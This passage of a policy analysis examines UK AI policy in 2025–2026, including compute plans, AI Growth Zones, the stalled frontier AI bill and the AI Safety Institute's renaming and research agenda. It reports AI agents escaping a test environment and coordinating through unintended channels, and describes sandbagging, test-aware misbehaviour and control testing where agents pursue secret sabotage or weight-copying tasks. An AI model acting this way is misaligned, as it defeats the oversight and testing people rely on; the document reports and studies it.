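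Both came in July 2025, a little after the spring deadline, in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, including a little over £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. UKRI, the main public funder of research, would build the supercomputer for science in general. In January 2026 Starmer wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand compute twentyfold, but only about half of that sum was for the twentyfold target.

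DSIT planned to spend about £250 million on AI computing in the first phase and about £750 million on the AIRR from 2027. Buying late makes sense while chips are getting cheaper, but it leaves researchers with a small resource for most of the period. At its theoretical maximum, the AIRR of 2025 would take about nine months to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's, the largest known. The AIRR of 2030 would take about two weeks, though a run of that size may no longer be impressive by then.

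In the roadmap, the government also adopted one of Clifford's expectations. He had called another 10,000-fold rise in frontier training compute likely. Officials wrote that demand for compute at the frontier "is set to increase 10,000 times by the end of the decade", dropping the "likely" and attaching no condition. If this rise and the planned 20-fold expansion of the AIRR both count from 2025, the AIRR would shrink to a five-hundredth of its present size relative to the frontier. Officials were much vaguer about what this compute would enable AI to do, writing that AI "will underpin everything from economic competitiveness to national security". This is close to Clifford's 2029 claim, without the year or the "if".

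DSIT also defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters most, rather than as isolation or self-sufficiency. Examples included directing compute to national priorities and protecting sensitive data. The capacity had to be physically in Britain, not only rented from abroad. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* described a wider goal of reducing reliance on foreign computing power. A data centre in Britain that a foreign company runs on foreign chips would meet DSIT's criteria but leave much of that reliance in place. Officials planned a mixture of dedicated supercomputers and cloud services, and in January 2026 they reported setting aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity.

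The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in July 2025, and ministers cited it as evidence that they were already keeping their promise to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold. But DSIT had almost certainly counted it in the 21 exaFLOPS from which the expansion starts. It was not a product of Clifford's plan either, since Starmer's officials had already named it in January 2025 as a machine that researchers would soon be able to use. The first clear addition was an upgrade at Cambridge, confirmed in January 2026, that was to make the university's supercomputing capacity six times as large by that spring. Ministers had promised a new facility a year earlier that would double the AIRR, and the Cambridge upgrade may be what it became.

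### AI Growth Zones

Most of Britain's computing power will be private, and the government is using AI Growth Zones to attract it. In a zone, the state speeds up planning approval and access to electricity, and companies pay for the data centres. Clifford suggested starting at Culham in Oxfordshire, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's headquarters, which has land and a large power supply. The government agreed the same day. It planned to find a private partner for a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre that could grow to 500 MW, and to reserve some secure capacity for the public sector.

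The roadmap set much larger aims. DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, three times the capacity of all its data centres in 2025. Each of a core group of zones was to serve at least 500 MW by then, and at least one zone was to exceed 1 GW. Officials said demand could be significantly higher if AI's abilities and adoption accelerated. The capacity target depends more on a forecast about AI than the government's other targets under the plan do, and it is the only one for which officials said how the forecast could prove too low.

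By January 2026 the UK government had designated five AI Growth Zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland. If four reached 500 MW and the fifth 1 GW, they would supply 3 GW, half of the forecast need. Ministers credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The government also offered cheaper electricity to zones in Scotland and north-east England, and £5 million for each zone to promote local use of AI.

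In January 2025 ministers counted more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres announced since the previous July, and in July 2025 they counted £44 billion over twelve months. They did not explain how far the figures overlap. DSIT argues that the largest projects would not be feasible in Britain without the zones. Testing that argument would require an estimate of the investment the zones added, and neither paper includes one. The progress report gives no figure for megawatts in operation and does not mention Culham. It lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the remaining tasks, and the government has set up a unit to arrange power, planning and customers for the first wave.

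### The Sovereign AI Unit

Ministers accepted recommendation 50, for a unit that would maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI, but changed it. Their January 2025 response promised a "function" that would help AI companies with sites, data, recruitment and contacts in the national security agencies. The function's listed tasks did not include direct investment in companies, which Clifford had wanted.

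The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for the following years, allocated up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, in partnership with the state-owned British Business Bank. DSIT guaranteed the unit a share of the AIRR and asked it to favour projects that would produce valuable intellectual property, fit the direction of the technology and give Britain strategic influence.

The unit's first agreements were with two developers of large models, the American company Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. DSIT wrote that they would give Britain a "stake" (DSIT's quotation marks) in frontier AI development. The aim was for strategically important companies to invest in Britain and stay there. Clifford had meant the reverse, that Britain would have an interest in the companies. An office in London brings jobs, tax and useful contacts, but it doesn't give the government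 a share of the profits or a formal say in how a company governs its models. Clifford had listed the London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI among Britain's existing strengths.

The largest sum ministers reported in the unit's first year was £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium led by the Diamond Light Source research facility. OpenBind is building an open dataset of how proteins bind to other molecules, for use in designing drugs with AI. The unit also gave computing time to a University of Cambridge team working on MACE, a model that simulates materials atom by atom. And it supported a fellowship, run by the investment firm Pillar VC and ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, that places AI specialists in British laboratories. These projects fit Clifford's advice to make concentrated bets where Britain has talent and data, but none of them is a frontier company, and £8 million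 is less than 2% of the unit's budget.

In January 2026 the government announced that the unit's next phase would begin in April, with James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital as chair. The unit's task was now to help British companies lead in "critical parts of the AI value chain". This goal is easier to achieve than creating a national champion at the frontier, since a company that designs chips or supplies scientific data could meet it.

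Burnham's government has continued in this direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced money for British AI firms and for chip design in Edinburgh. It also quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who did not want Britain to rely entirely on technology built overseas.

### Thirty-eight of fifty

The progress report of January 2026, *One Year On*, opens with forewords by Starmer and by Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary. Kendall wrote that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. A few pages later, officials wrote more carefully that they had met "our commitments against" 38 of the 50. These were the commitments in the government's response, some of which were only to explore an idea or publish a plan. The department could meet its commitment on the scaling service, for example, by scoping it, even if no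 such service existed.

Ministers reported that AI now assisted with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and that industry partners had delivered more than a million free AI courses. They had raised the goal to 10 million trained workers by 2030. These counts don't show what people learned or how many cancers doctors found earlier. All of the figures come from the government, which also runs the public dashboard that tracks the 50 actions.

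*One Year On* also changed the stated reason for the plan. Starmer now wrote that the government had launched it "because AI is progressing at extraordinary speed". Clifford had opened his plan with almost the same words, but Starmer's first foreword had not included them. Kendall described AI as "now a key driver of economic strength and hard power". That is weaker than Clifford's forecast for 2029, but it is unconditional and in the present tense, so nobody can check it against a later date. Neither Starmer nor Kendall said what AI would be able to do by 2030.

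The government did act on Clifford's expectation that AI would change the labour market, though he had written that it was unclear how and when. Ministers set up a cross-government unit to study the effects on jobs and advise on when new policies should take effect. In October 2026 the Treasury promised £10 million a year for such work. A unit that advises on timing is reasonable when the forecast is uncertain, but no particular level of job losses obliges it or ministers to act.

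### The frontier AI bill

The government promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful models by spring 2025. Ministers also intended to make the AI Safety Institute a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament establishes by law and a minister cannot simply close. A year later, *One Year On* reported on the half of recommendation 23 that concerned support for the institute, but left out the legislation.

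In autumn 2026, Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that the expected AI bill had not appeared under Starmer and that there was no movement on it under Burnham. The case for a bill had grown stronger over the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute went beyond what their operators intended during tests and development.

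On 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026) described these incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. He also reported a finding by the institute, the government's own testing body, that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. This was a more precise account of AI's pace than anything in the response or *One Year On*.

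The measures he listed were mostly about cyber security. They included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also mentioned advice the National Cyber Security Centre had published in August, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical services such as hospitals, energy suppliers and transport operators to manage cyber threats. He did not mention a frontier AI bill or a statutory basis for the institute. The closest he came to proposing new rules was promising to consider whether a forthcoming code of practice and existing technical guidance should cover autonomous systems in more detail.

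The omission matters because the cyber bill, as Narayan described it, places duties on organisations that might be attacked, while a frontier AI bill would place them on the companies that build the models. His evidence suggests that the developers' side needs more attention. He told Parliament that the organisations the agents reached had all met their countries' security standards. He also believed that known security measures and thorough monitoring by the people running the agents would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

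Narayan could reply that this is a reason not to hurry. If established practice would have worked, developers need to follow it, and guidance might get them to do so sooner than an Act of Parliament. He also argued that no country could deal with these risks alone. Most frontier developers are American, and a British law would reach them mainly through their offices and customers in Britain. A bill could also endanger the voluntary cooperation that gives the institute early access to models, which Clifford had asked ministers to protect above all. These arguments have some force, but they already applied in January 2025, when the government promised to consult.

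In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the relevant human authorities. Defining it by its consequences avoids the argument about what counts as human-level ability, but the definition would be hard to apply to a model before it had done such damage. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, which Sobel's did not have. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights separately called for an AI bill.

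Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, confirming that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

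Four days later Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, and the government announced further measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that ministers planned to amend the cyber bill to deal with AI incidents and loss of control. That would bring part of the missing subject into law through a bill already in progress, without the separate consultation promised in 2025. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported Narayan's assurance that the government would legislate wherever necessary, and the reply from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, that he had offered no new regulatory powers and no timetable.

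Burnham went further than his ministers on the pace of AI. On 30 November, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026), his office released remarks for a parliamentary committee saying that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". He accepted that the existing approach might not always be enough, and wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to discuss AI. The institute's tests partly support him, since the newest models had exceeded its trend. But "anyone" is too strong, because Clifford had told the government in January 2025 to expect rapid progress, and agents very soon. The government had accepted his recommendations without committing itself to either forecast.

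## Why the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

In January 2025 ministers accepted Clifford's advice to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and promised to give it a basis in law. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of ministers, military leaders and diplomats. Three days earlier, an AI summit in Paris had ended with a declaration that Britain declined to sign.

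Kyle announced several other changes along with the new name. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that people commit with AI, including making images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had said earlier that month that they would outlaw AI tools optimised for making such images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, on scientific abilities of frontier models that have both civilian and military uses. The government published an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. Kyle announced no new money for the institute.

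### The declaration Britain did not sign

The Paris AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February, was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Its declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the public interest, the gap in access to digital technology between countries, and the United Nations' development goals. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries signed it, including France, China and India. They wanted AI to be accessible, transparent, safe and trustworthy, and noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time.

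The United States refused to sign. Its vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

Britain also refused to sign, but gave a different reason. Its spokesperson agreed with much of the declaration but said it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied any link with the American decision, and a spokesman quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) described the refusal as a matter of "our own national interest". The Law Gazette observed that the two governments had apparently declined for contrary reasons. Vance thought governments were worrying too much about AI, while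 the British complaint, taken at face value, was that the signatories had paid too little attention to governance and national security.

It is less clear whether to take the government's reasons for not signing the Paris declaration at face value. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, struggled to see what in the text the government disagreed with. The lack of practical clarity is not a convincing objection on its own, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted as host, also contained few practical commitments. The objection about national security is more plausible, and Kyle repeated the theme in Munich that week. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, but it cited the industry's need for energy and its work with American partners, which the government had not given as reasons.

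In July 2025 Twycross (2025), a culture minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated the government's earlier explanation almost word for word, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. She also wrote that ministers still intended to legislate on AI, within "a broader global approach to AI security". In 2023 ministers would probably have written "AI safety" instead of "AI security".

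### Four explanations in ten days

The government explained the new name in a press release and in Kyle's speech, both on 14 February, and then in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, both on 24 February. All four texts mention chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. They differ on other points:

| | Press release | Munich speech | Written statement | Letter to Onwurah |
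|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | "will not focus on" | "not looking into" free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | "doesn't centre on" | "will not focus on" |
| Where the government deals with bias instead | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk from the models themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rising capabilities over 18 months | No | Yes | No | Yes |
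| Testing of models from every country | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives two accounts of how much was changing. Kyle is quoted as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". But the release also describes a "reset" and says that national security and protection from crime "will become" founding principles "from today". Ten days later, Kyle presented the change as continuity in a written statement titled *AI Security Institute*, telling MPs that national security would "continue to be" a driving principle and that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

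That is true of most of the institute's work, but not all of it. Its founding paper had made effects on society one of four areas for testing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalled Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited applications for grants on these subjects. Kyle's statement that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias leaves room for a small amount of such work, though the wording of the press release leaves less.

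Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias in AI, but it had not answered by the time he published. Kyle answered in both texts for Parliament. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing it, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe to adopt. As he described them, neither programme involves testing frontier models, which no part of government except the institute could do.

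#### Risks from the models

The most important omission from the press release is loss of control. Officials described only harm that people do with AI. Several news organisations based their stories on the release before Kyle spoke. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) and Meyer's article both appeared at one minute past midnight on the day of the speech. Meyer concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at "AI running amok". This was a reasonable reading of the release, but Kyle's speech later that day contradicted it.

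*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* is the strongest official text on advanced AI from this period. In the speech, Kyle named weapons, cyber-attacks and "how AI could undermine human control" as subjects of the institute's research. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said that losing control of advanced AI, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". In 2023 officials had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed. Clifford's plan, published a month before the speech, did not mention AGI.

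Kyle's claim is about how bad losing control of AGI would be, so somebody who thought that outcome very unlikely could agree with him. He gave no date for AGI and no probability of losing control of it. He did call it "almost certain" that capabilities relevant to national security would continue to improve in the near future, and he expected new risks from agents that complete tasks with little human instruction. Officials had also used the phrase "almost certain" in 2023, but with conditions that Kyle left out.

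Citing the institute's tests, he reported a clear upward trend over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. That period covers nearly all of the testing by the institute and the taskforce before it. In 2024, he said, models had for the first time performed at the level of someone with a PhD on sets of chemistry and biology questions. People could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. The chemistry and biology results show less than they might seem to, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon in a laboratory. The weakness of the safeguards is more worrying for a government concerned with misuse, because a model's refusal to help does little to prevent misuse if users can evade it.

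Kyle (2025) kept the 18-month trend in his letter to Onwurah and the warning about the models in both the letter and the statement. He dropped "AGI" and "catastrophic" from both. The version Parliament received therefore includes the possibility of loss of control, attributed to an expert report, but not the minister's own judgement of how serious it would be.

#### What "security" meant

The new name caused some confusion because "AI security" already had a different meaning. The institute's founding paper used it to mean protecting AI systems themselves, while Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from AI. Under the 2023 definitions, nearly everything on his list, including weapons and cyber-attacks, would count as AI safety.

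Some writers kept closer to the older meaning of "security". The technology site TechRadar called the change a "pivot to cybersecurity" in its headline. Rachovitsa (2025), *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, is a critical article by a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham. It defines AI security as the protection of models, systems and infrastructure from external threats and malicious actors, and concludes that the institute now works only on security risks. By that definition the institute had given up most of its former work, whereas in Kyle's sense it had given up rather little, mainly the study of bias.

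### The agreement with Anthropic

The government's new Sovereign AI Unit produced the memorandum with Anthropic, which covered public services and scientific research. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* reported that it was not legally binding and did not affect later government purchasing decisions. It was not exclusive, and ministers wanted similar agreements with other companies. They also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to infer how people use AI at work.

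The government announced the institute's new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. Only a few months earlier, the institute had tested Anthropic's model Claude before its release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to keep working closely with the institute. This was not improper, since the institute had always depended on voluntary access. But a government that hopes a company's products will improve its public services has a reason to prefer good test results, and the memorandum made this tension more visible.

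### Was safety missing from the January plan?

Some coverage presented the renaming as the second step in a retreat that had started with the Action Plan. Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, repeated TechCrunch's claim that the government's January document never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". She called the document the Plan for Change, which is the name of Starmer's wider programme for government, but the contents she described, such as AI Growth Zones and the use of public data to train models, fit the Action Plan.

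The claim is wrong about the published Action Plan, which uses the word "safety" 14 times, including in the heading of its section on regulation. It uses "threat" once, where Clifford praises police forces for using AI to detect threats. Only "harm" does not appear. Jennings-Trace also quoted a phrase about mainlining AI into the veins of public services, which Clifford did not use, so the original count may have been of the launch publicity.

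The critics were right about the plan's emphasis, however. Clifford wrote about safety as something Britain was good at and could benefit from. None of his 14 uses of the word describes a danger. Three are part of the institute's name, and most of the others concern Britain's leadership in safety, the researchers it attracts or the influence it brings.

The plan also offers little evidence that ministers had already lost interest in the institute. Clifford wanted the institute to "maintain and expand" its research on testing models, the foundations of safety and the resilience of society. He also asked it to expand its grants for research on "systemic AI safety", probably the programme Meyer referred to. The UK government agreed to both recommendations. A month later it told the institute not to focus on bias, a subject such grants might cover. Presumably ministers either had not settled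 on the new remit when they answered Clifford or did not think it conflicted with their answer.

### The reactions

Much of the criticism concerned the exclusion of bias. The longest version of Birtwistle's response appears in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that addressing national security threats was an essential duty of government and praised the quick action on criminal misuse. But he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope, and he doubted that they still had a plan for it elsewhere. He also wanted the government to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

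Kyle and Birtwistle both appealed to the International AI Safety Report and to public opinion. Kyle cited the report on the possibility that models themselves are dangerous, and Birtwistle cited its finding that AI already amplifies social and political biases. The report covers both topics. Kyle claimed that the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute, while Birtwistle thought that the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", but neither cited a survey.

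Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He warned that if the government did not examine the data that companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about that data out of public view.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, focused instead on the partnership with the defence laboratory, which she saw as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that adversaries can attack frontier models or extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating these weaknesses, but feared that quick, superficial checks would approve systems before they were ready. She called for independent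 evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. Her criticism would apply even if the institute had kept its old name, and Kyle's remarks in February did not answer it.

Others thought the name change mattered little. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, which favours faster adoption of AI, argued that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. She wanted ministers to turn it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Her statement supports Hogarth's claim of continuity better than anything the government published, because she thought the continuity was a mistake and had no reason to defend him. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, president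 of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who wanted the work to continue whatever the "title above the door" and argued that a country could not be secure if its AI was unsafe.

The security industry was more enthusiastic. Suzanne Button of Elastic, a software company that sells security products, told SC Media UK that the government was taking a pragmatic approach to immediate risks. Her examples of misuse included misinformation and the manipulation of public debate, neither of which is on the government's list. MLex, a regulatory news service, described the remit as broader than before, because the institute would go beyond existential risks to look at fraud and child sexual abuse. Within a day, observers had variously described the institute's work as narrower, broader and the same, all with some justification, because they were comparing it with different parts of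 its original remit.

### Three readings

The renaming can be read in at least three ways. Officials may have lowered their expectations of AI, or they may have expected more capable AI and decided to treat it as a security matter. The change may also have been mainly political and had little to do with expectations.

One possible explanation for the new name is that officials had come to see the scenarios discussed at Bletchley as distant or unlikely, and gave the institute more immediate work. The criminal misuse team fits this account. Kyle emphasised "real, tangible harms, happening right now", including a theft of $25 million by attackers who used live deepfakes on a video call. He also cited a fourfold increase in one year in reports of AI-generated child abuse material.

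The rest of the speech is hard to reconcile with lower expectations. Kyle reported a rising trend, forecast that it would continue and brought up AGI without any obvious need to. He probably wasn't trying to lower expectations, though the speech doesn't prove what officials privately believed, since a minister may exaggerate a danger to justify the body that studies it.

One reading is that the new name reflects a forecast of more capable AI. If models are getting better at chemistry, biology and hacking, and their safeguards do not hold, a government might reasonably want defence scientists and the intelligence agencies closer to the testing. This would explain why Kyle announced the change at a security conference and why he instructed the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers publish them openly. He had just mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose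 model had surprised many people the month before. This reading also fits the official reason for refusing to sign in Paris.

A growing threat from more capable AI doesn't explain why the institute's remit excludes bias. More capable AI would make more decisions about people, so bias would matter more. If Kyle expected the threat to grow, it is also unclear why he provided no new money or powers.

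**Politics.** The third reading begins with the timing. Vance dismissed worries about safety on 11 February, Axios had the new name from its sources on 13 February, and Kyle announced it on 14 February. In a statement for Axios, an American publication, Kyle called AI something "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Meyer concluded that Britain was falling into line with Donald Trump's administration. The exclusion of bias and free speech from the institute's work supports his view. Rachovitsa notes that Trump had ordered that American AI be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so a British institute that studied those subjects might have annoyed Trump. She also reports that Britain and the United States later proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members rejected it.

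Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The US did not rename its own institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Britain was anticipating American policy rather than copying it. The idea of dropping "safety" also predated Trump's return to office, as a bipartisan bill to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" had passed a congressional committee in 2024. Kyle's warning about losing control of AI was closer to the Bletchley agenda than to Vance's speech, though he took care to praise American companies.

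Rachovitsa also cites changes in the institute's vocabulary. It replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. Clifford had already written of "societal resilience research" at the institute in January, so the change to "resilience" may have begun before the renaming. The removals support her argument better.

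The change may also have been aimed at a domestic audience. Kyle presented the institute as a way to build public confidence, so that more people would use AI and the economy would grow. Both the Treasury and voters who know little about AI safety understand protection from fraud and child abuse.

These readings lead to different expectations about what would happen to the institute after February 2025:

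| | Lower expectations | More capable AI as a security matter | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | Flat or falling, with any new money for work on crime | Rising, with commitments for several years | Close to what ministers had already promised |
| **Research** | Less on autonomous agents and loss of control, more on tools that criminals already use | More on weapons, cyber-attacks, agents and loss of control | Mostly the same projects, some with new titles |
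| **Staff** | Fewer machine-learning specialists, more people from the police and Home Office | More specialists, and more people with security clearance | The same teams and leaders, plus a small and well-publicised crime team |

The two changes that attracted most attention in February, the cut in research on bias and the creation of the criminal misuse team, would fit all three readings, so they are of little use for choosing between them. Research on loss of control is the best test of the first reading. If officials had stopped taking advanced AI seriously, they would have had no reason to keep funding that research after dropping the word "safety".

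The other two readings are harder to separate because both could be true. If the government expected more dangerous models and also wanted good relations with Washington, the word "security" would have suited both purposes. Evidence that the expectation of more dangerous models mattered would have to be something new, such as a budget well above the level promised in 2023 or new powers for the institute. Even a larger budget would be ambiguous, since testing costs more as models improve and the institute has to compete with AI companies for staff.

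Published research will be an imperfect guide to the institute's work. Kyle said in Munich that the government could not publicly discuss the results of its tests of models from around the world and would share them with allies instead. If the institute published less about a subject after February 2025, it might have been doing less work on it or keeping more of that work secret.

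## What the institute worked on after its renaming

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after Kyle's speech in Munich, the institute published a research agenda. techUK (2025), the trade body for Britain's technology companies, described the institute's mission as "refined" to concentrate on the most serious risks. The institute's researchers warned that they could not publish the full scope of their methods and aims because the work was sensitive. The institute may therefore have continued work on subjects missing from the agenda. But if the agenda listed a team, a method and planned experiments for a subject, the institute was probably taking it seriously.

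### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out six areas of risk and three lines of work on remedies. Most of them grew out of the four areas that officials had chosen for testing in 2023. Crime was not entirely new either, since The Independent had reported in February that it was already part of the institute's remit.

| Subject | Before the renaming | In the agenda of May 2025 |
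|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tests of whether models help malicious users | More than 80 automated tests, plus probing by experts |
| Chemistry and biology | Tests of whether models help malicious users | Still a priority, as "dual-use science", but with no details |
| Safeguards | One of the four founding areas | A team that attacks safeguards and looks for better ones |
| Loss of control | One of the four founding areas | Three teams, for autonomous systems, control and alignment |
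| Crime | Part of the remit | A separate team |
| Effects on society | One of the four founding areas | "Societal resilience" and "human influence" |
| Bias | Part of Sunak's promise for the institute | Absent |

The criminal misuse team had received most of the publicity in February, but its first experiments were modest. The institute worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without auditors noticing. Researchers reworded the questions many times, put them to a range of models and used another language model to grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measured the models' willingness to help. The team had not yet tested whether the help was better than an internet search, but planned to do so later. The agenda listed child sexual abuse material, which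 Kyle had made a focus of the new team, only as an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring.

Loss of control takes up much more of the agenda. The autonomous systems team studies whether developers can control the models they have, and whether the models would try to escape that control. Its researchers borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. They were particularly worried about sandbagging, when a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small number of test runs would miss it. It might wait to misbehave until the date showed that testing before release must be over, or it might recognise a test and underperform. Any of these would mislead the institute, whose advice to ministers depends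 on test results.

Control research is meant to make a model safe to use even if it has harmful aims, for example by having a second model monitor it or by limiting what it can reach. The researchers sketched how an AI company could argue that an agent working internally would not leak sensitive data. The company would have to show that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability to steal data and that its safeguards worked as well in real use as in the test. It would also have to estimate the remaining risk cautiously. The institute built ControlArena, a set of software environments that imitate the systems of leading developers, to test safeguards. A test agent gets an ordinary job and a secret one, such as sabotaging safety research or copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

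The AI Security Institute's alignment team works on preventing AI systems from attempting harm. Its members wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, posted the day after the agenda, that no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI. Their initial aim was to make AI systems honest, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults. They combine proofs with experiments. An "asymptotic guarantee" is a proof that a system will have a certain property if its training has converged, meaning settled on a stable result. The researchers then need separate evidence that training does converge. It might not if, for instance, a model never tries the behaviour that would earn the best reward.

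The team hoped to apply this approach to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too complex to check directly. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute, and the team was looking for a way round this known weakness.

Ministers had mostly avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", but the institute's researchers used both as ordinary planning terms, though they gave no date for either. Researchers can prepare for something unlikely, so the agenda is not a forecast, but it is the clearest sign from 2025 that part of the British state was working on AI beyond human level as a practical problem.

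The AI Security Institute dropped bias from its research agenda, as the UK government's press release had said it would, but continued to study AI's effects on society. It planned to research excessive reliance on AI, markets made unstable by many interacting agents, changes in employment, and AI built into critical infrastructure. It presented societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, although effects on society had been part of its work from the beginning. The researchers wanted to concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they cannot necessarily control or consent to. Biased decisions about benefits or policing would seem to belong there, and their omission looks more like the result of an instruction than a scientific judgement. The work on resilience continued, and a partnership with Microsoft that the institute announced in May 2026 covers it.

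### Money and people

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute put its budget at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. Other published figures are harder to compare because some cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, counted £240 million from the British government in 2025. That is a little over three and a half times the £66 million annual budget, so it probably covered several years. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from 2026, gave figures of £360 million in total government funding and roughly 100 employees.

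| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute |
| 2025 | £240 million | Government funding awarded that year, according to Mint |
| June 2026 | £66 million | One financial year, according to the institute |
| 2026 | £360 million | Total government backing, according to The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Additional money in the Budget |

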